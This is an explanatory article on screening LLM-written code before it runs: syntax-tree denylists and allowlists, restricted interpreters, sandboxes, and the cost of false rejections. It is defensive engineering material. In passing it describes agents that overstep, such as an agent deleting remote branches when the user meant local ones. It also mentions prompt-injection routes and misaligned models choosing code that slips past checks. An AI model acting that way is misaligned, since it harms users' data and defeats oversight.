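# Sandbox safety checks on LLM-generated code: blocking file writes and subprocess calls, and the cost of false rejections

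## What are these safety checks, and why do they target file writes and subprocess calls?

Many software systems now run short programs as soon as a language model writes them, without a person reading the code first. A safety check decides whether such a program may run. The checks described here look mainly for code that changes files or starts other programs, and they reject the whole program if they find either. Some rejected programs would have done no harm, and in those cases whoever asked for the work gets a delay or an error instead of an answer.

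### One request, start to finish

Suppose a security analyst wants to know who is trying to guess passwords on an SSH server, the program that handles remote logins. The analyst has the server's log and types a request to find source IPs that produced 10 or more SSH authentication failures. This example comes from Luo, Piet and Wagner's *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which describes a system named Sieve. The paper's SSH log has 35,329 lines, which would be tedious to search by eye.

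Sieve first builds a prompt containing the question, example lines from the log, the columns the answer should have, and a few rules. The rules require the script to be in Python or Bash and forbid it from writing files or opening network connections. The model then returns a script. For this question, the script searches each line for two phrasings of a failed login, counts the matches per address, and prints the addresses with at least ten.

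Before running a script, Sieve parses its Python code into a syntax tree, in which each call and import is a node. It rejects any script that imports `subprocess`, calls `eval` or `exec`, performs any file write, or never refers to the log file the user supplied. Scripts that pass run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. Sieve's sandbox blocks outbound network access and writes outside the script's working directory, and in the researchers' tests it stopped any script after 1,200 seconds. Sieve then checks whether the output has the right number and type of columns.

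If any stage fails, Sieve adds the error message to the conversation and prompts the model again, up to four more times (the retry budget). Sieve treats a rejection by the safety check the same way as a crash, so the model receives the rejection message and writes another script. The script in the example only reads and prints, so it passes, and the analyst gets one row per address.

Having a person read the code first would defeat the purpose of some automated workflows. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), which presents a screening system from the bank Capital One, points to workflows that run without a user interface and must execute code as soon as the model produces it. People are also poor at this kind of review. In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, an AI system that carries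 out a task through a series of commands. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own machines. But real users of the agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they don't read them carefully.

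### Writes and new processes

A write primitive is a basic operation that creates, changes, moves or deletes a file. In Python, `open("report.csv", "w")` creates a file or empties an existing one, `os.remove` deletes one, and `shutil.move` moves one. In a shell, `>` (which sends a command's output to a file), `rm` and `mv` do the same.

A subprocess primitive starts another program or a shell. The usual ones in Python are `subprocess.run` and `os.system`. Nearly every line of a shell script starts another program, because commands like `grep` and `sort` are themselves programs, so a ban on all new processes would block almost all shell scripting. Sieve's check for Bash instead scans for `rm`, `mv`, redirection and `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights.

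A program that answers a question about a data file needs to read the file, do some arithmetic, and print the result. Counting failed logins, for example, doesn't require writing a new file or starting a subprocess, so blocking both seems unlikely to reject much legitimate code.

Changes to files also persist after the run ends. An analyst who gets a wrong count can run a corrected script, but that won't bring back a deleted log. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of 51 tests for environments that run untrusted code. Many of the tests involve creating, moving, renaming or deleting files, or changing their contents or permissions. The harms listed in the paper include code that creates files until the system runs out of resources and code that deletes critical folders. The paper is about malicious code, but most of these harms can also happen by accident, as when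 a buggy loop fills a disk.

Reading files can also be dangerous because they may contain passwords, but a leak happens only if the data gets out. Luo and colleagues note that with the network blocked, anything a script reads can reach only the output seen by the analyst, who already had access to the log.

Subprocess calls are a concern because rules applied to the first program may not apply to a second program that it starts. A static check inspects a program's text or structure without running it, so any other program the code starts goes unchecked. Run-time restrictions can have the same gap. The documentation for Deno, a JavaScript runtime that restricts programs through permissions, warns that a subprocess runs with its own permissions, outside the sandbox, so allowing subprocesses amounts to granting full access. Some operating-system limits do extend to child processes, which is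 one argument for relying on those limits.

### A model that errs, and an attacker who steers it

How much a check can achieve depends on the source of the harm. The software developer Simon Willison distinguishes agents that do damage by accident from people who hide instructions to an agent in content it reads. He worries more about the second problem, called prompt injection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes more finely between four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, be redirected by an injected instruction, or be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. In the first two, a cooperative model errs and there is no attacker. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the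 agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a delete, when the user may have meant only the local copies. For the design of a check, a misaligned model is like an attacker, because either may be choosing code that will pass.

A static check is a reasonable safeguard when the model is cooperative. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems*, had models write code for problems in statistical mechanics and refused any import that wasn't on an allowlist of twelve modules, mostly for mathematics. (Sieve uses the opposite, a denylist of forbidden imports.) They describe the arrangement as "an integrity check on a cooperative proposer, not an adversarial sandbox" and accept that a deliberate bypass may still get through. No one should expect much more from a static check. If a model uses `os.remove` out of habit, the check stops the script and the model tries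 something else.

An attacker is harder to guard against, partly because the harmful code need not be in the program being checked. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a defense that intercepts an agent's requests to the operating system. It assumes a model that is not malicious but makes mistakes and can be manipulated, and it considers four routes of attack: text injected into the prompt, a tool whose behavior differs from its description, a malicious script already on the machine, and a poisoned code repository. In the last three, the model did not write the harmful code, so a scan of the model's own script would not find it.

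Sieve is exposed to the first route, because anyone who can trigger log entries can put text in front of the model. Luo and colleagues reply that an analyst would have to read and reason about those lines anyway. This slightly understates the risk, because an analyst can discount a hostile line, while a script written under its influence just runs. Their stronger point is that the sandbox blocks file writes, network access and new processes, whatever code the model was induced to write. They describe the arrangement as defense in depth that offers no guarantees. A script could still pass every check and return the wrong rows.

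### Counting the errors

A check can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | The check lets the program run | The check rejects the program |
|---|---|---|
| **The program is harmless and serves a legitimate request** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The program should not run** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false rejection rate uses the top row only:

false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ (false rejections + correct acceptances)

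The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable programs that the check blocks. The false acceptance rate is the number of false acceptances divided by the number of programs that should have been refused. The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on both rates and on what proportion of the submitted programs are bad. If every program submitted in a day is harmless, every rejection that day is false, however good the check is.

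Shinde and colleagues tested their system on 164 safe and 470 unsafe programs. It allowed 98.1% of the safe programs and blocked all of the unsafe ones, so its false rejection rate was 1.9%, or three programs, and its false acceptance rate was zero. On the same set, CodeShield, a static scanner from Meta, allowed 93% of the safe programs and blocked 68% of the unsafe ones, so its rates were 7% and 32%. The comparison favors the researchers' system because they configured it with the minimum permissions needed to run the safe samples, then measured how many of those same samples ran.

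The other thing to ask of any such rate is what it counts. Sieve judges whole programs. Checks on agents usually judge one tool call at a time, a tool call being a single action such as running a command or editing a file, and a refusal at that level is a denial, after which the rest of the work may continue. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic found that its check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That sounds negligible, but a session contains many calls. If each harmless call has probability *p* of a false denial, and the denials are independent, then the chance of at least one in *n* calls is

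1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.4%, that comes to about 10% for a session of 26 calls and 33% for one of 100. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial. The two 10% figures aren't directly comparable, since Gusto's also covers correct denials and its sessions may be longer or shorter than 26 calls. Still, they show how a check that rarely denies a call can regularly affect sessions.

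When Luo and colleagues switched retries off, the safety check rejected the script for 23% of queries on average. Each of those queries scored zero, so every rejection in that setup was also a failed task. The researchers wrote all the questions themselves, and all were legitimate, but a script generated for a legitimate question could still be harmful.

The task success rate is the share of tasks completed correctly with the check in place. Joos and Pradel found that 0.25% of benign tool calls failed under their defense when there was no attack, yet the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with the defense and 71.47% without it. They treat these two rates as equal. The agent learned of each denial and continued working. A refusal can therefore prevent an answer or have no measurable effect, depending on what the system does next. Sieve's 23% and Anthropic's 0.4% measure different things, so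 they aren't directly comparable.

### From the 2021 sandbox to screening

Confining generated code is an older practice than screening it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and tested it on 164 programming problems with 200 samples each, or 32,800 programs in one evaluation. The programs ran inside gVisor, a container runtime that emulates the host machine's resources so that programs do not touch the real ones, and firewall rules blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed. The aim was to keep programs from changing the host, staying on it after the run, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out. This setup allowed programs to contain any code and relied on the container to limit the harm. The evaluation code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, also has a function that disables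 various destructive operations before a test, with a warning that it "is NOT a security sandbox".

Later systems screen code before running it. Sieve, Capital One's system and *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) all do this. The *SpatialClaw* agent answers questions about images and video by writing Python one piece at a time. A static checker examines each piece, rejects disallowed modules and unsafe built-in functions, and returns a short error so the model can fix the code. *MoMHa* (2026) screens the programs that a model writes to control other language-model calls. Its denylist includes the `subprocess` and `shutil` modules, the names `system`, `Popen` and `rmtree`, and the function `open`, which is also the ordinary way to read a file in Python.

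## How does a check find a file write or a subprocess call before the code runs?

A static check searches a program for imports and function calls that appear on a list. A function's name often isn't enough, because the same function can be harmless or not depending on how the program uses it. A check can ban `open` outright, as *MoMHa* does. A check that allows reading but forbids writing has to inspect the mode, the argument that determines whether `open` reads or writes, which requires the program's structure as well as its text.

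### Parse, walk, compare

Python's built-in parser turns a program's text into a syntax tree without executing any of it. For the line `open("report.csv", "w")`, the tree contains a call node, with the name `open` and the constants `"report.csv"` and `"w"` below it. Parsing drops comments and turns quoted text into constants, so the check won't flag a call that appears only in a comment or a string. Parsing fails only if the text isn't valid Python, in which case the program couldn't have run anyway.

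A simple check built on the tree takes about fifteen lines:

```
check(text):
 1  tree = parse(text); if parsing fails, return REJECT("syntax error")
 2  full_name = {}
 3  for each import in tree:
 4      if its module is in BANNED_MODULES:
 5          return REJECT(line, "import of " + module)
 6      full_name[local name] = module, or module.function
 7  for each call in tree:
 8      f = name of the called function, expanded with full_name
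 9      if f is in BANNED_CALLS:
10          return REJECT(line, "call to " + f)
11      if f is "open":
12          mode = the mode argument, or "r" if there is none
13          if mode is not a plain string, or contains w, a, x or +:
14              return REJECT(line, "open for writing")
15  return ACCEPT
```

Suppose `BANNED_MODULES` contains `subprocess` and `shutil`, and `BANNED_CALLS` contains `os.system`, `os.remove`, `os.rename`, `eval` and `exec`. `eval` and `exec` run text as code. That text may not exist until the program is running, so the check can't always inspect it beforehand.

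Lines 3 to 6 compare each import with the list and record what the program calls it, because Python lets a program pick its own names. After `import pandas as pd`, the name `pd` refers to the pandas library, and after `from os import system`, `system` refers to `os.system`. Line 8 uses the record to recover each function's full name before comparing it with the list.

Lines 11 to 14 inspect the mode in which the program opens a file. The letter `w` empties an existing file or creates a new one, `a` adds to the end of a file, `x` creates a new file and fails if it already exists, and `+` permits both reading and writing. When the mode is a variable, as in `open(path, mode)`, the tree contains only the variable's name, so a check must accept or reject the call without the mode's value, and this one rejects it.

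The loops on lines 3 and 7 walk the whole tree, so they visit every import and call, including those inside functions and branches that may never run.

### Three scripts

This script counts failed logins:

```
import re
count = 0
for line in open("auth.log"):
    if re.search("Failed password", line):
        count += 1
print(count)
```

The module `re`, which searches text for patterns, isn't on the list. The script makes three calls, to `open`, `re.search` and `print`. The call to `open` has no mode argument, so line 12 fills in `"r"`, and the check accepts the script.

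The next one saves a result:

```
with open("summary.txt", "w") as out:
    out.write("Failed logins: 12")
```

The script has no imports. The check reaches the call to `open`, finds `"w"`, and rejects the script with the reason "open for writing". It doesn't need a rule about `out.write`, because Python doesn't let a program write to a file it opened for reading. Controlling `open` therefore covers everything a program does with the files it opens with `open`.

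The last script starts another program:

```
from os import system
system("sort auth.log")
```

The import passes because the list doesn't ban `os`, which has many harmless uses, such as joining the parts of a file path. But line 6 has recorded that `system` refers to `os.system`, so the check rejects the second line. Sorting a log does no damage, but the check tests for the subprocess primitive regardless of what the program is for.

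Each rejection includes a line number and a reason, which the model can use if it tries again. SpatialClaw, Cho and colleagues' system for questions about images and video, returns a message that names the forbidden module, function or pattern, in the same form as an ordinary run-time error. The smolagents library runs agents that act by writing Python. In the examples in Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, its error for a program that imports `os` also lists every module the program could have imported.

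### Text, tree or interpreter

The pseudocode checks the syntax tree against a denylist. There are three common alternatives. A check can search the program's text for suspicious words without parsing it, or compare the tree with an allowlist. The system can also pass the tree to a restricted interpreter, which executes the nodes one at a time and stops at any operation it doesn't permit.

The table compares all four on the same code fragments. The text search looks for the word `remove`. The denylist is the pseudocode above. The allowlist permits imports of only `re` and `math`, and the restricted interpreter enforces the same allowlist while the program runs.

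| Fragment | Text search | Denylist on the tree | Allowlist on the tree | Restricted interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `# remove blank lines` (a comment) | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Ignores it |
| `numbers.remove(3)` (takes 3 out of a list) | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Runs it |
| `import os`, then `os.remove("old.csv")` | Rejects | Rejects at the call | Rejects at the import | Stops at the import |
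| `import csv` (a module for tables of data) | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Stops at the import |

All four methods catch the deletion, but text search also flags harmless uses of `remove`, and the allowlist rejects useful modules that nobody thought to include.

### Where text search still helps

*Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about images by writing code that crops, rotates or enhances them. Its sandbox scans each program for a list of dangerous operations, such as `remove`, `unlink` (another name for deleting a file), `move` and `rename`. If it finds one, it skips the program and returns an error. It also stops any program after ten seconds. The paper doesn't specify whether the scan reads the program's text or its syntax tree, but it does describe using the tree for other purposes, such as correcting crop coordinates that fall outside the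 image.

All four of those names concern files that already exist. Thyme can't ban all writing, because the model has to save a processed image before it can look at it. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem with a similar model. Its static scan blocks code that deletes, moves or renames files, while the sandbox sends all reading and writing to a controlled workspace. This division seems sensible, because the scan doesn't have to distinguish acceptable saves from unacceptable ones.

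SpatialClaw uses both methods. Its check walks the syntax tree to find file operations, network access, `eval` and `exec`, and direct imports of GPU libraries. A separate pass then searches the text for method calls that write files, such as `.save` and `.to_csv`.

This second pass catches calls that name resolution misses. In pandas, `table.to_csv("out.csv")` writes a table to a file. The tree shows a call to `to_csv` on a variable named `table`, but Python determines what kind of object that variable holds only when the program runs. Import records don't help, because the program never imported `table`. A list containing the full name of the pandas method would therefore never match, so Cho and colleagues search for the ending, `to_csv`, instead.

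A tree-based check can do the same thing by comparing only the last part of a name. *MoMHa* keeps a separate list of these endings. Either way, the check will also catch an unrelated method with the same name.

### Denylists on the tree

The main difficulty with a denylist is making it complete, because Python's standard library has many functions that write files or start programs, and each needs an entry. *MoMHa* bans more than a dozen modules, including `os`, `pathlib`, `tempfile` and `glob`, which blocks many of these functions but also blocks harmless ones for handling paths.

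The list depends on the kind of task. For mathematical reasoning, *MoMHa* permits `eval` and `compile`, because programs need them to parse expressions, but still bans the other calls on its list. For text classification, it applies the standard import bans and is otherwise permissive. It is strictest with coding agents and database queries, which can import only from a short allowlist. One system can therefore use both a blocklist and an allowlist, depending on how much risk its designers see in the task.

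*MoMHa* also requires every program to define a class named `Harness` with two particular methods. This requirement has little to do with safety, but once a system has parsed the code, checking for other problems takes almost no extra work. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies 29 static checks to model-written control programs, and only six concern security. The rest look for mistakes such as a missing return value, a possible division by zero, or an output outside the permitted range.

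### Allowlists on the tree

A developer writing an allowlist needs to anticipate every useful function, which is easier when the programs all do similar work, but doesn't need to anticipate every dangerous one.

For example, DrugClaw, a system that answers questions about drugs, has a model write a short program for each database query (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*). The program may import only four modules, `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. The researchers chose the first three because they suffice for most queries, and added `statistics` for jobs like taking the median of repeated measurements. The program also gets twenty basic functions and types, such as `len`, `sorted` and `print`, but not `open`.

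Wang and colleagues also restrict the grammar, to rule out unbounded loops and constructs that make static analysis harder. Their check rejects any program that contains one of nine kinds of node, including `while` loops, `with` blocks, class definitions and `lambda` (which defines a small function inside an expression). Programs can still use `for` loops, which are usually enough for going through a list of records. This leaves a small subset of Python that is easier to check than the full language, and the check rejects fewer than 1% of the programs.

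*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to code for biology. A model writes functions that each compute a property of a DNA or RNA sequence, such as how often a pattern occurs. The prompts contain rows from the user's data, so a malicious data file could influence the code. The check permits imports only from a short list and refuses any reference to `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr`, even if the program never calls it. (`getattr` looks up part of an object by a name that the program may compute as it runs.) It also refuses attributes whose names begin and end with a double underscore, which Python reserves for its own internals. At the top level, a file may contain only imports and function definitions.

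Banning `open` barely restricts SeqMaestro, because each function receives its sequence as an argument and has no file to read. The same rule would seriously impair Sieve, the log-search system, because its scripts have to open a log.

After the check, Saveliev and colleagues' SeqMaestro compiles the syntax tree it inspected, so the code that runs is the code that passed. Many systems instead check a program's text and then pass that text to Python, which parses it again. Compiling the inspected tree directly removes one possible source of error without making the rules stricter. As a second layer of protection, SeqMaestro runs its functions with a minimal set of built-ins and a restricted import mechanism.

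STELP, the Capital One system, also begins with an allowlist. Shinde and colleagues let each organization configure which parts of Python's grammar, which functions and which libraries a program may use. For their safety test, they permitted eight standard modules and ordinary constructs such as assignments, `if` statements and loops. They left out `open`, so programs under that configuration couldn't read files. After this first stage, STELP works more like an interpreter.

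### Running the tree under supervision

Smolagents includes a local executor that loads the code's syntax tree and carries out each operation itself instead of using Python's normal interpreter. It refuses any import the user hasn't authorized and raises an error for any operation its developers haven't defined. The version that *Secure code execution* describes stops a `while` loop after a million iterations. Hugging Face later added a step that inspects every value an operation returns and blocks it if it is a dangerous function or module.

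A static check couldn't do that last step, because the values don't exist until the code runs. By the time a program calls `open`, the file mode is also a definite string, even if it came from a variable, so the guess on line 13 of the pseudocode is no longer necessary. *ExecuGraph* (2026) describes a sandbox for generated backend code that replaces Python's built-in functions with a reduced set, which excludes `open` for writing.

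STELP rewrites the program so that each kind of node has its own function, with safety controls built in. For Python, it rewrites and runs the program one statement at a time. The function for calls checks each one against a list of permitted calls. Calls to outside tools also get time limits and automatic retries, and go through a proxy that runs them in isolation. In the safety test, Shinde and colleagues limited loops to 100,000 iterations and whole programs to 200 milliseconds.

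STELP stopped all 470 unsafe programs in that test. It stopped 311 for calling a function that wasn't on the list and 22 for importing a module that wasn't. Another 70 contained a loop beginning `while True`, which STELP catches on the tree. At least 60 stopped for reasons that only appear during a run: 19 reached the time limit, 11 nested their function calls too deeply, and 30 ended in errors such as a wrong data type or a division by zero. STELP therefore had to run some of the unsafe programs to stop them all.

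A drawback of supervision is that an interpreter may stop a program halfway, whereas a static check rejects the whole program before any of it runs. In one STELP example, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database, and finally tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks it at the last line, after the earlier lines have run. If the program has changed the database, blocking it doesn't undo the change.

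The extra work also takes a little time. Shinde and colleagues timed 262 sample programs and found that STELP took a median of 0.19 milliseconds longer than ordinary Python, and at most 520 milliseconds longer. Loops added more overhead than other kinds of statement. On 361 programs that fitted the permitted grammar, STELP's output was always correct.

Most of these designs restrict ordinary Python, but *monty 0.0.21*, an experimental interpreter for code written by AI, doesn't use the standard Python interpreter at all. Programs can't access files, the network or environment settings unless the surrounding application explicitly provides that access, so there is less to search for before the code runs. Its developers report startup times in microseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a container.

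Hugging Face's *Python code executors* states that smolagents' local executor "is not a security sandbox", and the checks described here aren't security boundaries either.

### Why no static check can be exact

Better rules can reduce the number of mistakes, but a result from the theory of computation implies that no set of rules can eliminate them.

No check can always finish and always answer correctly whether another program will write a file. Suppose one could. Take any program P that only calculates and never writes anything, and add a line at the end that writes a file. The combined program writes a file exactly when P finishes, so the check would determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The same argument works for starting another program instead of writing a file.

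A time limit weakens this result in theory, because it is possible to compute whether a program will write a file within ten seconds on a given computer with given input. But the only general way to do so is to run the program for ten seconds or simulate running it, and a static check is supposed to work without doing either.

STELP can recognize `while True` in the syntax tree, but Shinde and colleagues found that it detected some other endless loops, and deadlocks (where parts of a program wait for each other forever), only when the program timed out. STELP's test configuration also rejects the many harmless programs that use `while True` with a `break` to end the loop once the work is done.

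Similar trouble arises with file writes. Consider this fragment:

```
if len(lines) < 0:
    os.remove("auth.log")
```

A list can't have a negative length, so the deletion never happens, but the pseudocode rejects the program because the tree contains the call. A restricted interpreter that permitted `os` would run the program without deleting anything. A better static check could recognize this case, but Turing's result guarantees that there would be other cases it couldn't recognize.

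Any check that always returns a verdict must therefore reject some programs that would never have written a file or accept some that will, and many checks do both. Designers can choose which mistake to favor by deciding how the check handles code it can't classify. A denylist lets unfamiliar code through, while an allowlist blocks it. Line 13 of the pseudocode rejects a mode argument it can't determine, which blocks some programs that only read files, but accepting it would let through some that write them.

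A check can more easily favor rejection when the system has another way to get an answer. If DrugClaw's check rejects a program, the system sends the original query to the database's standard search function, which still retrieves something but without the program's special filtering. SeqMaestro discards and counts a rejected function, since the model proposes many others. In Sieve, by contrast, the script is the only way to get an answer.

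## Why are legitimate programs rejected?

Turing's result guarantees that a check will make some mistakes, but most false rejections probably have more ordinary causes, such as a rule that matches the wrong method or a list that omits a useful module. Better analysis helps when a check misjudges what a program does, and a better list helps when the designers left something harmless off an allowlist or put it on a denylist. Sometimes a check applies its rule correctly but the program it rejects is harmless, and that program will run only if the operator changes the policy to permit it.

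Luo and colleagues report how often Sieve's check rejected a script, but not which rule each script broke, so it's hard to say which causes are most common. The short programs below are constructed examples.

### Names with more than one meaning

```
ports.remove(80)
line = line.replace("\t", " ")
table = table.rename(columns={"src": "source_ip"})
```

The first line removes a number from a list, the second replaces tabs with spaces in text, and the third renames a column in a pandas table. None of them accesses a file. But `os.remove` deletes a file, and `os.replace` and `os.rename` move one, so a check that compares only the last part of each name would reject all three lines. Scripts that process text use `replace` very often, so this check would reject many legitimate programs.

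Better analysis prevents most of these false rejections. The pseudocode in the previous section accepts all three lines because it compares full names, and none of these variables is the module `os`. It is harder to identify methods that change files when they share a name with harmless ones. For example, the file path objects in Python's `pathlib` module also have a `rename` method. A check can distinguish a path from a table by finding the earlier line that created the object or by examining the arguments, since only the table version accepts `columns=`. A restricted interpreter has access to the object itself, so it doesn't need to infer the type.

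Shell scripts have the same problem with words and symbols:

```
grep "sudo:" auth.log
awk '$2 > 10' counts.txt
```

The first command searches a log for uses of `sudo` without running it. The second prints the rows whose second column is above 10, so its `>` is a comparison, not a redirection. Sieve's Bash check scans for both `sudo` and redirection, and whether it would reject these commands depends on how it treats quoted text. Security analysts are more likely than most people to search for `sudo` or `rm`, because intruders run those commands.

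Text patterns for spotting suspicious content can be very unreliable. For *SkillCorpus*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected about 821,000 skill files, which contain written instructions (and sometimes scripts) that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. When they checked 100 skills by hand, several of their patterns had false-positive rates above 90%. They kept those patterns just for logging. Only one pattern, for malware, can still exclude a file by itself.

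The 90% figure presumably means that more than nine in ten matches were harmless. The false rejection rate, which is the share of harmless files that a pattern would block, could still be small if the pattern rarely matches. The exact rates are uncertain because a sample of 100 leaves few matches for each pattern. The same patterns would probably do better on generated programs, since a program usually contains a command to run it, while skill files are largely prose and may mention a dangerous command to warn against it.

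SkillCorpus relies on a language model that reads the whole file for most safety decisions. It doesn't compare the model's judgments with those of human reviewers, so it isn't clear how much more accurate the model is. Its policy on warnings seems sensible, though. Five kinds of warning exclude a skill outright. Others, such as a destructive action without confirmation, only lower the skill's score, because whoever deploys it can add a confirmation prompt.

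### Writes that never reach a file

```
import io, sys
buffer = io.StringIO()
buffer.write("10.0.0.5,12\n")
sys.stdout.write(buffer.getvalue())
```

The first `write` call stores text in memory and the second prints it. A rule against every method named `write` would reject both. The pseudocode accepts them because it checks only how a program opens files.

The pandas method `to_csv` is harder to check because it doesn't always write a file. `table.to_csv("out.csv")` creates a file, but `table.to_csv()` returns the table as text, and `table.to_csv(sys.stdout)` prints it. SpatialClaw searches the program's text for `.to_csv`, which appears in all three. A better check would inspect the first argument, much as the pseudocode inspects the mode of `open`. If that argument is a variable, the check may still be unable to determine whether the call writes a file.

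Refining the list of blocked operations can prevent some false rejections. For example, many shell commands end in `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages by redirecting them to a special file. A blanket ban on redirection rejects these commands, but an exception for `/dev/null` would allow them.

### Charts and other harmless files

```
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
plt.bar(["10.0.0.5", "10.0.0.9"], [12, 31])
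plt.savefig("failures.png")
```

Even a perfect analysis would find that this program creates a file. The risk depends on where the file goes. Saving the chart can't do any damage in an empty scratch folder that the system deletes after the run, but in a folder with the user's own data it could overwrite an older chart with the same name.

The solution is a policy that permits writing in certain folders. A static check can apply that policy when the path is a plain string, as it is here, but many programs build their paths as they run, so the limit is easier to enforce at runtime. The Python package *safepyrun 0.2.11*, which runs model-written code inside the user's own Python process, blocks writes outside approved directories this way.

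Sieve's static check rejects any file write, but its sandbox permits writes in the script's working directory. The check would therefore reject the chart program even though the sandbox would have let it save the chart. This matters little to Luo and colleagues, because Sieve takes its answers from printed output, not images. A system meant to produce charts couldn't use the same check.

### Side effects of libraries

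```
from sklearn.model_selection import cross_val_score
scores = cross_val_score(model, data, labels, n_jobs=4)
```

This program uses scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to test a model on several portions of a dataset. The setting `n_jobs=4` spreads the work over four processes. The program's code contains no subprocess primitive, so a static check accepts it, but a run-time ban on new processes then stops it. This is technically a false denial, not a false rejection, but the user still gets an error. That error may also be harder to understand, because it comes from inside the library and might not mention the rule.

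Libraries write files as well. Matplotlib, for example, saves a list of available fonts the first time it runs. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an agent framework for research groups that keeps its sandbox active from the first import, because importing a module runs its top-level code. This precaution is reasonable, but it also applies the sandbox's limits to whatever a library does as it loads.

Better analysis of the program won't fix this, since the relevant code is in the library. In principle a check could analyze the library too, but libraries can be enormous and often include code in other languages. The model can sometimes avoid the problem, here by setting `n_jobs=1` and accepting a slower run. Otherwise the operator has to grant an exception. *safepyrun 0.2.11* permits subprocesses and outside writes within functions the user has explicitly marked as trusted. That solves the problem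 for a known library, but the user then has to trust everything the function does.

Caches need only a narrower exception. In AgentBouncer, a defense for coding agents, Joos and Pradel use a language model to judge requests to access files. They tell the model that folders such as `/root/.cache` hold ordinary data written by the agent's tools. A program writing to `/root` would look suspicious on most machines, where the folder belongs to the administrator, but in this sandbox the agent runs as the administrator and `/root` is its home folder.

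### Gaps in the list

```
from collections import Counter
failures = Counter(["10.0.0.5", "10.0.0.9", "10.0.0.5"])
```

DrugClaw, the drug-information system by Wang and colleagues, permits only the modules and basic functions its designers expected programs to need, so it can reject harmless programs. For example, Sieve's script for the question about failed logins uses `Counter`, which counts how often each item appears. DrugClaw would reject this script at the import because `collections` isn't among the four modules it permits. Its list of basic functions includes `min`, `max` and `sum` but not `round`, although rounding a number isn't dangerous.

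Denylists cause the same problem when they ban a whole module because of a few functions. *Code Security*, a page in the documentation for the agent framework KodeAgent, lists `urllib` among the network modules that the framework's check flags. But `urllib.parse`, which is part of that module, splits web addresses into their components without making any network requests. Listing individual functions would avoid such mistakes, but the list to maintain would be longer.

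Shinde and colleagues built STELP's allowlist by starting from programs already known to be safe, and found that it needed little tuning after that. But such a list will work well on later programs only if they resemble the original ones.

### Names that programs define for themselves

An allowlist of names has a further difficulty, because programs also make up names of their own:

```
def controller(state):
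    def limit(x):
        upper = 50
        return min(x, upper)
    return limit(state["reduction"])
```

*From Language Models to Control Policies* reports an audit of controllers that a model wrote for a steel-rolling mill and improved over repeated attempts. One static check tested whether the names in each program were permitted. In the search run that produced the best controller, the model started putting helper functions inside the main function at the seventh iteration. The check didn't recognize these helpers' names, and it produced the security warnings from then on.

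Extending the list wouldn't solve this, because the model can choose new names every time. The check has to first collect the names a program defines, including those in nested functions, and then compare only the remaining names with the list. This is fairly easy to add because Python's scoping rules are well documented.

These warnings didn't cause any controller to be rejected. A stricter system that rejected every program with a warning would have lost the best controller, which had three. Across all 174 controllers in the audit, the number of warnings rose slightly with performance (a rank correlation of 0.16), because better controllers tended to be longer and set off more checks. Filtering by number of warnings would therefore be slightly more likely to remove better controllers than worse ones.

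The audit also raised false alarms because of ordinary bugs. One stage ran each controller on test inputs that included lists of permitted actions. Some lists were one entry too short, and some permitted a value of zero that the real environment forbids. Each mistake affected 11 controllers, so 22 appeared to break rules until the researchers corrected the inputs. Another bug had the opposite effect, and the audit reported a property as proved for 63 controllers when it had proved it for none. Running a checker on programs with known answers would help find such bugs before it rejects legitimate ones.

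### Rules about form

```
n, steps = 40, 0
while n > 1:
    n = n // 2
    steps += 1
```

A loop that halves a number until it reaches 1 is certain to end, but DrugClaw would reject it because it bans all `while` loops. It also bans `lambda`, which rules out `sorted(records, key=lambda r: r["dose"])`, a common way to sort records by one field. The model can define a named function instead, which DrugClaw permits.

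KodeAgent spares many legitimate programs by flagging `while True` only when the loop has no `break`, though a program with a `break` may never reach it. Another option is to permit `while` and rely on a time limit. Wang and colleagues already stop any DrugClaw program that exceeds its time budget, so their ban on `while` adds less protection than it seems to. The ban's main remaining benefit is keeping the programs easy to analyze.

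Other rules about form are more relevant to getting the right answer. Sieve requires a script to take the log's name from the command line. The first script in the previous section, which counts failed logins, opens `auth.log` by name, so it would pass the pseudocode's check but fail Sieve's. The rule is useful because a script with a fixed file name could read the wrong log, but if the name is right, the rejection is false.

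A system can also repair such mistakes itself. Zhang and colleagues found that small models often indent code incorrectly or leave an input undefined. Before running a program, their Thyme sandbox corrects the formatting, defines the path to the image, and imports common packages. Automatic repair works best when there is only one plausible fix, as with a missing path when the user supplied a single image.

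### Requests that require a write

Suppose a user asks for a log to be split into one file per day. Part of the program might look like this:

```
with open("2026-03-01.log", "w") as out:
    out.writelines(lines_for_day)
```

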